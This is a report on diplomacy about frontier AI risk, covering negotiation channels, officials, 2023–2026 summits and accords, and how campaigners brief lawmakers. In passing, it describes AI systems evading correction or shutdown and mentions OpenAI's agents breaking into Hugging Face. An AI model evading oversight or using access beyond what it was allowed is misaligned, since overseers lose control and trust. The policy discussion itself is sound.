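# Diplomacy on frontier AI risk: how governments, experts and AI companies conduct private talks

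## The people, the channels and the risks under discussion

In diplomacy on frontier AI risk, governments, AI companies and independent experts try to agree on how to handle the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The companies that develop these systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are called frontier labs. Some of this diplomacy happens in public, at summits and before parliaments, but much of it happens in private, such as when a scientist briefs a prime minister or former officials from rival states meet to compare concerns. Governments held their first summit on the subject in November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England. Three years later, AI was a regular topic at meetings between the presidents of the United States and China.

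### The risks

The parties mostly discuss four dangers. Frontier systems can find and exploit flaws in software, so they could let many more attackers break into banks, hospitals or power grids. They could also guide a small group through making a biological or chemical weapon that once required a team of specialists. Developers could lose control of a system that pursues goals they did not intend and evades attempts to correct it or shut it down. Armed forces that rely on AI could unintentionally start or widen a war because a system misread a signal or acted faster than commanders could follow.

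Rivals can probably find common ground most easily on cyber attacks and biological weapons, since the attacker both sides fear is often a third party. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, two former US officials who have spent seven years in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, discussed this on *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings. Hass thought AI-assisted threats to critical infrastructure concerned both governments most. Edelman added that Chinese counterparts had raised bio-terrorism by non-state groups, though he doubted the two presidents could discuss anything so sensitive.

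Senior leaders now discuss loss of control too. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee in late 2026 that AI could escape human control, according to Gulf News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

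Not every government ranks these four dangers first. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, places the sharpest division between the developed and the developing world. The more than 1,500 written submissions that the United Nations gathered before its 2026 talks on AI partly support this view. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first. An expert who meets a minister to discuss catastrophic risks may find that the minister wants to discuss infrastructure such as data centres.

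### Why arms control is an imperfect model

Arms control developed around weapons that states built, owned and could count. Private companies invented modern AI, with a lot of help from universities, so Edelman concludes that no state has a monopoly on it. The companies also know the most about what a new system can do, because they test it first.

The US government depends on AI companies' cooperation for early access to their models. Under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order disclaims any licence or permit requirement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US body that tests advanced models, also works through agreements. Tanner and colleagues list agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI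 from May 2026.

In early December 2026, the AI sector warned that advances in the technology could undermine the encryption behind online banking and government data, according to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*. The same week, the White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Whichever assessment is right, the government was responding to discoveries the companies had made.

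A government negotiates with both foreign governments and AI companies, and what it can offer the former depends on the latter. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing models before release. Many of those practices are internal to the companies, so an American negotiator who promises to share them first needs the companies' consent or a law that compels disclosure.

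Governments do have some leverage over AI companies. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, for example, orders US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Guest, Aird and Heide judge in *International AI safety dialogues* (2023) that the Chinese government probably has more political influence over its companies and universities than the US government has over its own. That makes it easier for Chinese officials to speak for Chinese labs, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know when a Chinese scientist is speaking independently.

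### The vocabulary of the talks

Diplomats sort talks between countries into tracks. Track 1 means official talks between governments. Track 1.5 mixes officials, who often attend in a personal capacity, with outside experts. Track 2 brings together people who do not represent their governments. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the phrase "Track Two diplomacy" in 1981, with hostile groups and nations in mind. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) stresses that neither Track 1.5 nor Track 2 carries official weight. Both let people say things in private that their governments cannot or will not say.

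The boundaries between the numbered tracks are blurry. A Track 2 participant can have close professional contacts in government and still count as unofficial, as long as everyone understands that he speaks for himself. Usage of the term "back channel" also varies. USIP mentions it as a common label for Track 1.5 and Track 2, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, defines back-channel talks as secret communications between countries, which could include Track 1. More seriously, the scheme has no track for meetings between ministers and chief executives, which make up a large share of diplomacy on AI.

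A sherpa is the official who negotiates on a leader's behalf before a summit. International Business Times' *G20 Sherpas* describes senior diplomats and officials who negotiate the leaders' declaration in advance. A deliverable is a result that the parties plan to announce. A readout is one participant's published account of a meeting. RFE/RL's *Were We On The Same Call?* compares the White House and Kremlin statements on one phone call between Presidents Biden and Putin and finds that they differed a lot. Chinese and US officials also described their AI talks differently. China's commerce ministry placed its first AI dialogue with Washington within a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), while Bessent spoke of a new dialogue on "SI".

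Since September 2026, "super intelligence", or SI, has been the US government's official term for AI in general, but elsewhere it means AI that far surpasses humans. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on the new usage, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Private talks are held under different levels of confidentiality. Under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute, participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for or who else attended. Organisers who want stricter terms can hold the meeting off the record. In a confidential briefing, the parties agree not to publish the content. The briefing is classified only if a government has put it under its secrecy law. People who work outside government tend to confuse confidential and classified briefings, but disclosing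 the content is a crime only if it is classified.

Three terms describe what comes out of the talks. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law requires it to keep, such as the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. An AI safety or security institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is CAISI. An incident channel is an agreed line through which one party warns another of a serious AI incident. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set one up.

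### Who takes part

The government office with the most influence over AI is often not the one whose name suggests it. Leaders' own offices have taken over much of the subject. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's director general for AI, Ollie Ilott, also heads the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. National security councils, the staffs that coordinate foreign, defence and intelligence policy for a leader, deal with the military and intelligence side. Foreign ministries run the formal process, and technology ministries supply the expertise. In Washington, the Treasury has also become influential. It shares the lead on early access to models with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, while the national standards institute that houses CAISI is only consulted. In China, five national ministries and commissions, including those for foreign affairs, industry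 and science, organised the 2026 World AI Conference with the Shanghai government.

The labs send their chief executives to meet leaders, and their policy staff handle the other talks. Some of those staff come from politics, such as George Osborne, a former British finance minister who heads OpenAI's division for work with countries. Labs also negotiate with one another. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

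Scientists provide evidence, and some are careful not to go further. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who chair the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, declined to make policy recommendations in its first report because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Think tanks and universities host unofficial talks; Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held theirs on AI and national security for seven years. Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute work mainly through public statements, which give officials a reason to take a meeting.

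Foundations and public figures can bring together people who would not otherwise meet. King Charles III gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran the confidential discussions that followed. Those discussions produced a set of principles, which the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents as a framework and expressly not as a system of regulation.

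After the first official US-China AI talks in 2024, Xu and Sun observed in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* that most participants in Track 2 dialogues on AI came from foreign policy and the military rather than technical fields. They argue that this pulls discussion towards geopolitics and away from problems that engineers could solve together.

### Matching the aim to the channel

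The right channel depends on what a person wants from it, and above all on whether anybody has to be bound by the result.

| Aim | Channel | Who can bind whom | Deniability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform a leader | Confidential briefing to the leader or the leader's office | Nobody; the leader may then instruct officials | High while both sides keep quiet | Fast once the briefer has access |
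| Test an idea with a rival | Track 2, or Track 1.5 if officials should hear it directly | Nobody | Near total in Track 2, weaker when officials attend | Slow, often years |
| Settle a point with a rival government | Track 1 | Each government binds itself, politically or by treaty | Low for the meeting, higher for its content | Months, with long stalls |
| Obtain a company's promise | Direct talks between government and company | The company binds itself; the government can enforce only through law or contract | Low once the company signs in public | Weeks to months |
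| Agree a text among many states | Summit or UN process | Governments bind themselves; companies only through later national law | None for the text, some for the drafting | A year or more |
| Warn of an incident | Incident channel between governments, or a lab's report to a government | Nobody, unless an agreement or law creates a duty to warn | Low towards the recipient, high towards the public | Hours, if the line already exists |

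The main appeal of Track 2 talks to governments is deniability. Edelman says governments have "total deniability" in the outcomes, so they can pick up an idea or walk away from it. The drawback is that nothing happens unless someone takes the idea to an official. USIP calls the ways of doing this "transfer" mechanisms, such as confidential briefings and memos. Progress is also uneven. Hass recalls rounds of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden gains.

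Companies can move faster than states because each needs only its own consent. On 3 December 2026, the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that month and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The review would come about four months after signature, under a promise that no court will enforce.

Agreements among many states take longer. UN members committed themselves to a global dialogue on AI in 2024 and held its first session in July 2026, after six months of structured consultations. Burnham wants world leaders to ratify an AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, a year after he announced the aim. A text that needs every signature can include only what the most reluctant signatory will accept, so he will also need US support. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump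 said that the US opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

An incident channel can carry a warning in minutes, but the parties must first agree on who answers and what counts as an incident. In November 2026, some weeks after the two presidents announced their channel, Bessent still described it as something the two countries were establishing.

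### Intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder talks

Edelman explains that in UN language, "intergovernmental" generally means that companies and civil society are not invited. "Multi-stakeholder" talks include them alongside states, a practice that internet policy made familiar over the past two decades. Talks between governments alone can produce commitments between states, but they leave out the people who know the systems best. Including those people brings both their knowledge and their commercial interests into the talks.

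The question underlies the popular proposal for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Edelman accepts that the idea is clear but doubts that one organisation could serve as a clearing house, partly because international bodies may be even slower than national governments, which already struggle to keep up.

Many recent events mix the two forms. The Geneva dialogue in July 2026 included all 193 UN member states, along with companies, academics and civil society. At the G7 summit in Évian a month earlier, executives from several labs joined the leaders for a working lunch, but only the leaders adopted the declarations. An attendance list therefore doesn't show who had a say over the text.

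### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists the presidents' 2026 meetings in order, and Tanner and colleagues give dates for most of that summer's multilateral events.

- November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- November 2023: Presidents Biden and Xi agree to open official talks on AI.
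- 14 May 2024: US and Chinese officials hold the first such talks, in Geneva.
- May 2024: governments and labs meet in Seoul for the second AI summit.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit.
- July 2025: China's premier, Li Qiang, proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization.
- February 2026: India hosts the next AI summit, in New Delhi.
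- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and announce that official AI talks will resume.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary early access to frontier models.
- 15–17 June 2026: lab executives join G7 leaders at Évian.
- 6–7 July 2026: the UN holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva.
- 17–20 July 2026: China hosts the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
- September 2026: King Charles convenes AI leaders at Dumfries House.
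- September 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Washington on an AI incident channel.
- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House accord.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agree on human involvement in military AI decisions.
- 3 December 2026: US officials and the accord's signatories set dates for auditors and board committees.
- 4 December 2026: the Ditchley Foundation publishes the Dumfries House Principles.
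- Mid-December 2026: the G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

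## Reaching a head of government or a minister

A head of government hears about AI risk from many people at once, and mostly in summary. Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, described what had informed Biden's view to the Associated Press in October 2023, when Biden signed an executive order on AI. Biden had discussed the subject with his cabinet and science advisers, and had questioned executives and campaigners about it. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. Reed, who watched it with him, said the film gave Biden plenty more to worry about. It is hard to credit the order to any one of these influences.

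### How the subject gets to the leader

Most requests for a meeting go first to the private office, the small staff that runs a leader's diary and decides which papers the leader reads. In Britain, a request from an outside scientist usually goes to a private secretary or a political adviser. That person asks the responsible department whether the prime minister should accept, and the department writes the briefing note for the meeting. Officials who dislike the visitor's message can therefore comment on it before the prime minister hears it. The White House chief of staff and the personal staffs of European commissioners, known as cabinets, do similar work. These staff have to justify half an hour of the leader's time, so a request that names a decision the leader faces has a better chance than an offer to explain AI.

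Science and security advisers already see the leader regularly. A science adviser mostly explains what the evidence supports, while a security adviser deals with adversaries, so the choice of adviser affects how the leader first understands the problem. Security advisers can often get a warning to the leader faster, but they may treat it as a matter of rivalry. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, called AI a "national security issue" in September 2026 and argued against a pause because other countries would keep developing it, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

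A speculative risk can get more political attention when an intelligence chief raises it than when a campaigner does. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said in October 2025 that autonomous systems might one day evade human control, though he added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, then quoted the warning in a question to the government, which was scheduled for debate in the House of Lords in January 2026.

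Personal envoys can bring issues to a leader as well as speak for one. Before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, appointed Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former G7 sherpa, as his representatives. They negotiated with other governments and the labs, and could report back without going through a ministry. Trusted outsiders with no formal post can also advise a leader's staff. NBC News reported in November 2023 that Barack Obama had spent months advising Biden's staff on the executive order on AI.

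China's leaders hear from outsiders through more formal channels. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, holds study sessions at which an expert lectures. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture at the April 2025 session on AI. Scholars and state journalists also write "internal reference" reports that circulate only among officials. A foreign scientist will rarely be able to contribute to either, so the practical route is through a Chinese colleague who already does.

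Some executives can speak to a leader directly, without going through an intermediary. In September 2026, Trump called Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. AFP reported that Huang and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", both still advised the president (Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026)).

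### Finding out who holds the AI file

An AI "file" is the responsibility for the subject inside a government, and several offices usually share it. Job titles are a less reliable guide to each office's influence than who drafts the leader's decisions, who chairs the meeting where ministries settle their disagreements, and whom the leader takes along to meet a company or a foreign counterpart. It also matters who controls money or legal powers, because an adviser may talk often with the president and still be unable to instruct any officials.

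| Government | Leader's level | Ministry or regulator | Technical advice and testing | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Super Intelligence Force, reporting to Trump and his chief of staff | Treasury, with two security agencies, on early access to models | CAISI | Director of national intelligence; Pentagon |
| United Kingdom | Prime Minister's AI Taskforce in the Cabinet Office | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | AISI, part of that department | National security adviser; MI5; GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
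| European Union | Commission president's cabinet; national leaders in the European Council | The Commission's AI Office | AI Office, with a panel of independent scientists | Mostly member states |
| China | Party leadership, including its Central Science and Technology Commission | Cyberspace Administration; ministries for industry, science and foreign affairs | China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes | Party security bodies; armed forces |

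The American point of contact changed on 4 October 2026, when Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator who has never worked in the technology industry, though he helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice (Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*).

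Anyone trying to persuade Clayton should start with his terms of reference. He had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so the deadline falls around the start of February 2027 if the count began on the day of the announcement. The Wall Street Journal reported that the group's charter also covers how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government, and how the government could respond better under existing law (Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*). Clayton has already publicly rejected a pause, but a concrete proposal on incident reporting fits the work he has to deliver.

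In Britain, Ollie Ilott's Taskforce is the first place to try. The science department still matters because AISI is part of it. In January 2026, Liz Kendall was its secretary of state and Kanishka Narayan was its minister for AI. The prime minister has changed since then, so anyone planning an approach would need to check who holds each post now.

The EU has no single leader to reach, because the Commission regulates AI models while the member states remain responsible for national security. Henna Virkkunen took charge of the Commission's technology policy in December 2024, and the AI Office works under her. This Commission's term runs until 2029. The AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026, so the AI Office deals with the labs as a regulator. A warning about model testing therefore belongs with the Commission, but one about an attack on a power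 grid may have to go to a national government, such as France's or Germany's.

China's system is the hardest for outsiders to understand, because the party sets policy and the ministries carry it out. The Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services offered to the public, the foreign ministry speaks on international governance, and the commerce ministry announced the AI dialogue with Washington. A foreign visitor who meets one of these ministries has reached officials who handle only part of AI policy, and often cannot tell whether they will pass the message on.

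### Three closed meetings compared

Three well-known meetings between politicians and AI specialists had different hosts and very different results.

| | Downing Street, 24 May 2023 | Senate AI Insight Forums, September–December 2023 | Hinton's briefing, 16 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who arranged it | The prime minister's office | Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, with one Democrat and two Republicans | Senator Bernie Sanders |
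| Who was in the room | Sunak, his technology secretary Chloe Smith, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | At the first forum, more than 60 senators and 22 guests, including executives, researchers and union leaders | Members of Congress; Geoffrey Hinton and two other invited experts |
| What was said | Risks from disinformation to "existential threats"; voluntary safety measures; international cooperation | By Schumer's account, every guest agreed that government had a role in regulating AI | By Hinton's public account, AI could get out of control and development should slow down |
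| What followed | A summit announcement and promises of early access to models within three weeks | A policy road map in May 2024, but no comprehensive law | No federal AI law before the midterm elections |
| How we know | The government's published account | Written statements and remarks to reporters | The invitation and remarks to reporters |

The Downing Street meeting looks the most effective. On 7 June 2023, Sunak announced what became the Bletchley summit, and on 12 June he said that the three labs had promised early or priority access to their models for safety research. But his government had announced £100 million for an expert taskforce on AI a month before the meeting, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also been to the White House on 4 May. The three chief executives probably helped a prime minister who was already acting on AI to act faster, and they could offer him access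 to their models on the spot. The public account of the meeting lists the topics but does not attribute any argument to anyone, so it is not clear from it who persuaded whom.

The Insight Forums had the most prominent guests, with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman at the first session. Schumer closed that session to the press and had senators submit questions in writing. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that billionaires were lobbying Congress behind closed doors, and Senator Josh Hawley stayed away. Senators learned a lot about AI over the nine forums, but they were not given a bill to vote on. The organisers instead published a road map that called for $32 billion a year in non-defence AI spending and left legislation to the committees. By September 2026, such efforts had still not got beyond basic proposals and road maps, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan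 Times carried as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since, came to the Capitol at Sanders's invitation. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from the invitation letter that Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra would join him. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Cotra had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hinton and Sanders already knew each other before the hour-long briefing, having appeared together at Georgetown University ten months earlier, according to Combs (2025), in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*.

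Published accounts give little detail about what Hinton said in the briefing. His best-known line is that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, which draws on NBC News, places the warning in the briefing, but Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, places it outside the door as he left. There is no transcript, so the public knows only what Hinton wanted reporters to hear, which may differ from what he told the members.

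Many politicians look at a briefing's host before its guests, so having Senator Bernie Sanders as host may have narrowed this one's appeal. He had his own bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator was running, according to his office, so colleagues who opposed the bill had a reason to be wary. A Republican-led House subcommittee had drawn members of both parties to a roundtable with executives and academics in April 2026. The Associated Press named at least four members of each party who spoke, and Republican Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction" (WTOP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026)).

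Congress was already alarmed when Hinton arrived. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days, dozens of lawmakers were promoting proposals, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the subject "scary stuff" on television. The House then had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. A briefing was very unlikely to produce a law in that time. Hinton's may have more influence later, because House Democrats had considered creating a select committee on AI if they won the chamber, and they won it on 3 November.

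### Trump and the limits of access

President Trump's statements in autumn 2026 are a harder test of what access can achieve, because almost every important figure in the industry could reach him. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman and Musk agreed within hours. Trump answered on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". It was his third rejection of safety rules in three days (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). In the telephone call to Huang that month, he told the audience that the fear of an AI takeover was a "hoax".

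On 29 September, Trump hosted the executives at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Huang sat beside the president. Anthropic's Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had earlier told CNN that he had raised with Trump the idea of Congress meeting AI executives. Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

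Trump softened his language in November, a few days after Democrats won the midterm elections. "I don't mind guardrails," he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, and said he was open to working with Democrats on them, but he did not want rules that would put the US in "a deep second position" behind China (bdnews24's *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

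The timing of Trump's November remark suggests that the executives had not persuaded him. He softened his language some six weeks after their September meeting, when he faced a Congress that the other party would soon control. The remark may not have been much of a change either. The Wall Street Journal had reported in September that Trump had previously favoured "kill switches", which would let people shut down a dangerous system, while warning about burdensome regulation. He could accept safeguards in principle throughout the autumn, as long as they did not slow the US in its race with China.

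Access seems to have worked best for people who asked for something compatible with that condition, such as a voluntary accord or a task force to keep America ahead. Amodei had as much access on 29 September as any other signatory but left without the slower pace he had asked for. Still, public remarks are weak evidence of what a president has privately accepted. Clayton's report, and the orders Trump gives after reading it, will be better evidence of his position than another interview.

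### Choosing the messenger

Scientists with no product to sell are the most credible source on whether a danger is real. It helps Hinton that he can say he gave up his position at Google to speak freely. Scientists are weaker on what a government should do next, and they disagree with one another, so an adviser who dislikes the message can usually find a professor who rejects it. Forecasts are also easier to dismiss than events. Cotra was useful at the Sanders briefing because she could describe something that had already happened.

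An executive knows what unreleased systems can do and can make promises during the meeting. But an executive's warning about AI can seem self-interested, because it also advertises how powerful the company's product is, and new rules may hurt smaller competitors more. Executives who ask for a slowdown also face the objection that they could slow down on their own. Sacks, who supported the idea of slowing down, told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". An executive needs a good answer to that, for example that slowing down alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival. Closeness to a leader also attracts attention from abroad. In November 2026, after a media report made allegations about Huang, Nvidia said it was examining whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him; nobody had established that it had (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says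 AI risks can be managed*).

Of the people who can warn a leader about AI risk, officials often have the most effect. They can use classified information, they are there to follow up the next day, and they can turn a leader's vague interest into an instruction. But an official serves the government's policy and may soften a warning that contradicts it. Officials also have to defend their budgets, so a leader may wonder whether an agency that reports a new threat simply wants money to fight it.

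Campaigners are good at making a subject hard for politicians to ignore. ControlAI, a British group that wants a ban on superintelligence, had the support of more than 100 parliamentarians by the end of 2025. Such support gives ministers a political reason to listen. But everybody knows the campaigner's conclusion in advance, so a leader who opposes it may see no point in meeting. Coxon combined an insider's authority with a campaigner's freedom, which helps to explain his impact, but a researcher who has resigned can't use the same approach again.

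The best person to send depends on what the leader doubts. A leader who thinks the danger is science fiction should hear from a scientist or from somebody who investigated a real incident. If the leader accepts the danger but thinks nothing can be done, an official with a workable plan is more useful. An AI company executive is the right person when the leader wants to know whether the industry would cooperate. If the office allows two visitors, an independent scientist and an official make a strong pair, because the scientist can answer questions about the evidence and the official can take responsibility for the next step.

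## Preparing and giving a briefing

Few people who brief politicians on AI risk publish an account of how they did it. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the campaign group ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, has published two, including some of her mistakes. Her methods are a better model for campaigners than for government scientists, because ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence and she was trying to win support as well as explain the subject.

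### What the ControlAI figures show

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. She gave 126 directly to parliamentarians and 14 to staff only. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

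She asked parliamentarians to support a public statement that repeats a warning about extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Her earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that one in three of those she had met by mid-May 2025 did so. ControlAI (2026) later put its success rate with UK lawmakers at about one in two. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a forum post by lgonza and a co-author, gives 48.5%, excluding politicians who signed without a meeting or before it began. Both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they declare as a conflict of interest.

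The UK parliamentary campaign had over 100 supporters by February 2026, but not all of them came from García Martínez's 140 meetings. Her success rate therefore can't be put at seven in ten by dividing supporters by meetings. About three staff worked on the campaign, and some politicians signed by email without meeting anyone. lgonza estimates that emails from constituents alone brought in five to ten supporters.

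Even one in two says little about how persuasive the briefings were. People who accept a stranger's invitation to hear about AI risk are probably more open to it than people who ignore the email. The rate may have risen because the pitch improved, but the campaign also became easier to join. After it reached 40 or 50 supporters, García Martínez found that they began introducing colleagues, who arrived with a recommendation from someone they trusted. By July 2026 a peer and former Labour MP, Luciana Berger, was leading the effort in Westminster, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

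### Researching the person and asking for a meeting

Before each meeting, García Martínez looks up the parliamentarian's role, current campaigns and past remarks on AI. This is easy because anyone can search Hansard, the official record of debates in the UK Parliament, by speaker and keyword. A briefer who skips this step may waste part of the meeting explaining AI regulation that the parliamentarian helped to write.

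She expected listeners' party to matter most but found that their personal background mattered more. Some had studied computer science or had a child who worked in technology. Preparing one message for Labour and another for the Conservatives is therefore mostly wasted effort. It is also risky, because politicians from different parties talk to one another and will notice if the message changes.

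The most useful thing to look for is a promise the listener has already made. In a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, leticiagarcia (2025) explained how she used one. The Labour government had promised to turn AI companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties, so she asked Labour members to keep that promise and Conservatives to press the government to keep it. Politicians can agree to this more easily than they can adopt a campaigner's idea.

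At first she approached only parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow and reached few people. Writing to all parliamentarians worked better than she expected, largely because their offices had nobody to research the subject. MPs typically had three to five staff, who mostly handled constituents' problems, and some peers had none. About 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly through occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT, and many valued a 45-minute explanation. These figures are from spring 2025, so listeners are probably better informed now.

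A briefer can also choose between private meetings and a group session. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Extreme risks from AI*, a 90-minute webinar for parliamentarians around the world, had seven speakers. A group session reaches more people, but a politician is less likely to ask a basic question in front of colleagues. García Martínez found that parliamentarians and their staff liked having somewhere private to ask "silly questions".

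She kept writing when nobody answered, since a busy office may have missed the first email. She says nobody got angry and some people thanked her. A polite reply that offers sympathy but no date is a worse sign than silence. After such a reply, an introduction from a colleague will probably help more than another email.

### The opening

García Martínez once turned down an MP's offer of coffee because the queue was long and the meeting was short. Her colleague accepted, and told her afterwards that people who rush to their talking points seem to want only a sale. A briefer has to watch the time, but a listener who feels treated impersonally is unlikely to agree to a second meeting.

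When she turns to the subject, she cites authorities before making any argument. She shows the listener a 2023 statement, signed by many AI scientists and company heads, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Listeners scan the names and sometimes remark on one, such as Bill Gates. She can then ask what worried these people, which leads into the explanation. If she began by claiming that AI could cause human extinction, the listener would ask how, and she would have to defend a frightening idea with no credentials of her own.

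Opening a briefing with a statement signed by experts probably works well, because it gives a busy person a reason to keep listening. It can also make experts seem more united than they are. The signatories chose to sign, so the list cannot show how many of their colleagues disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival.

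The authorities cited in a briefing also tend to overlap. For loss of control, García Martínez cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report and a speech by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. But Kyle was quoting the report, and Bengio, who led it, also signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on AI risk. A listener may therefore take these as three independent warnings when there are closer to two.

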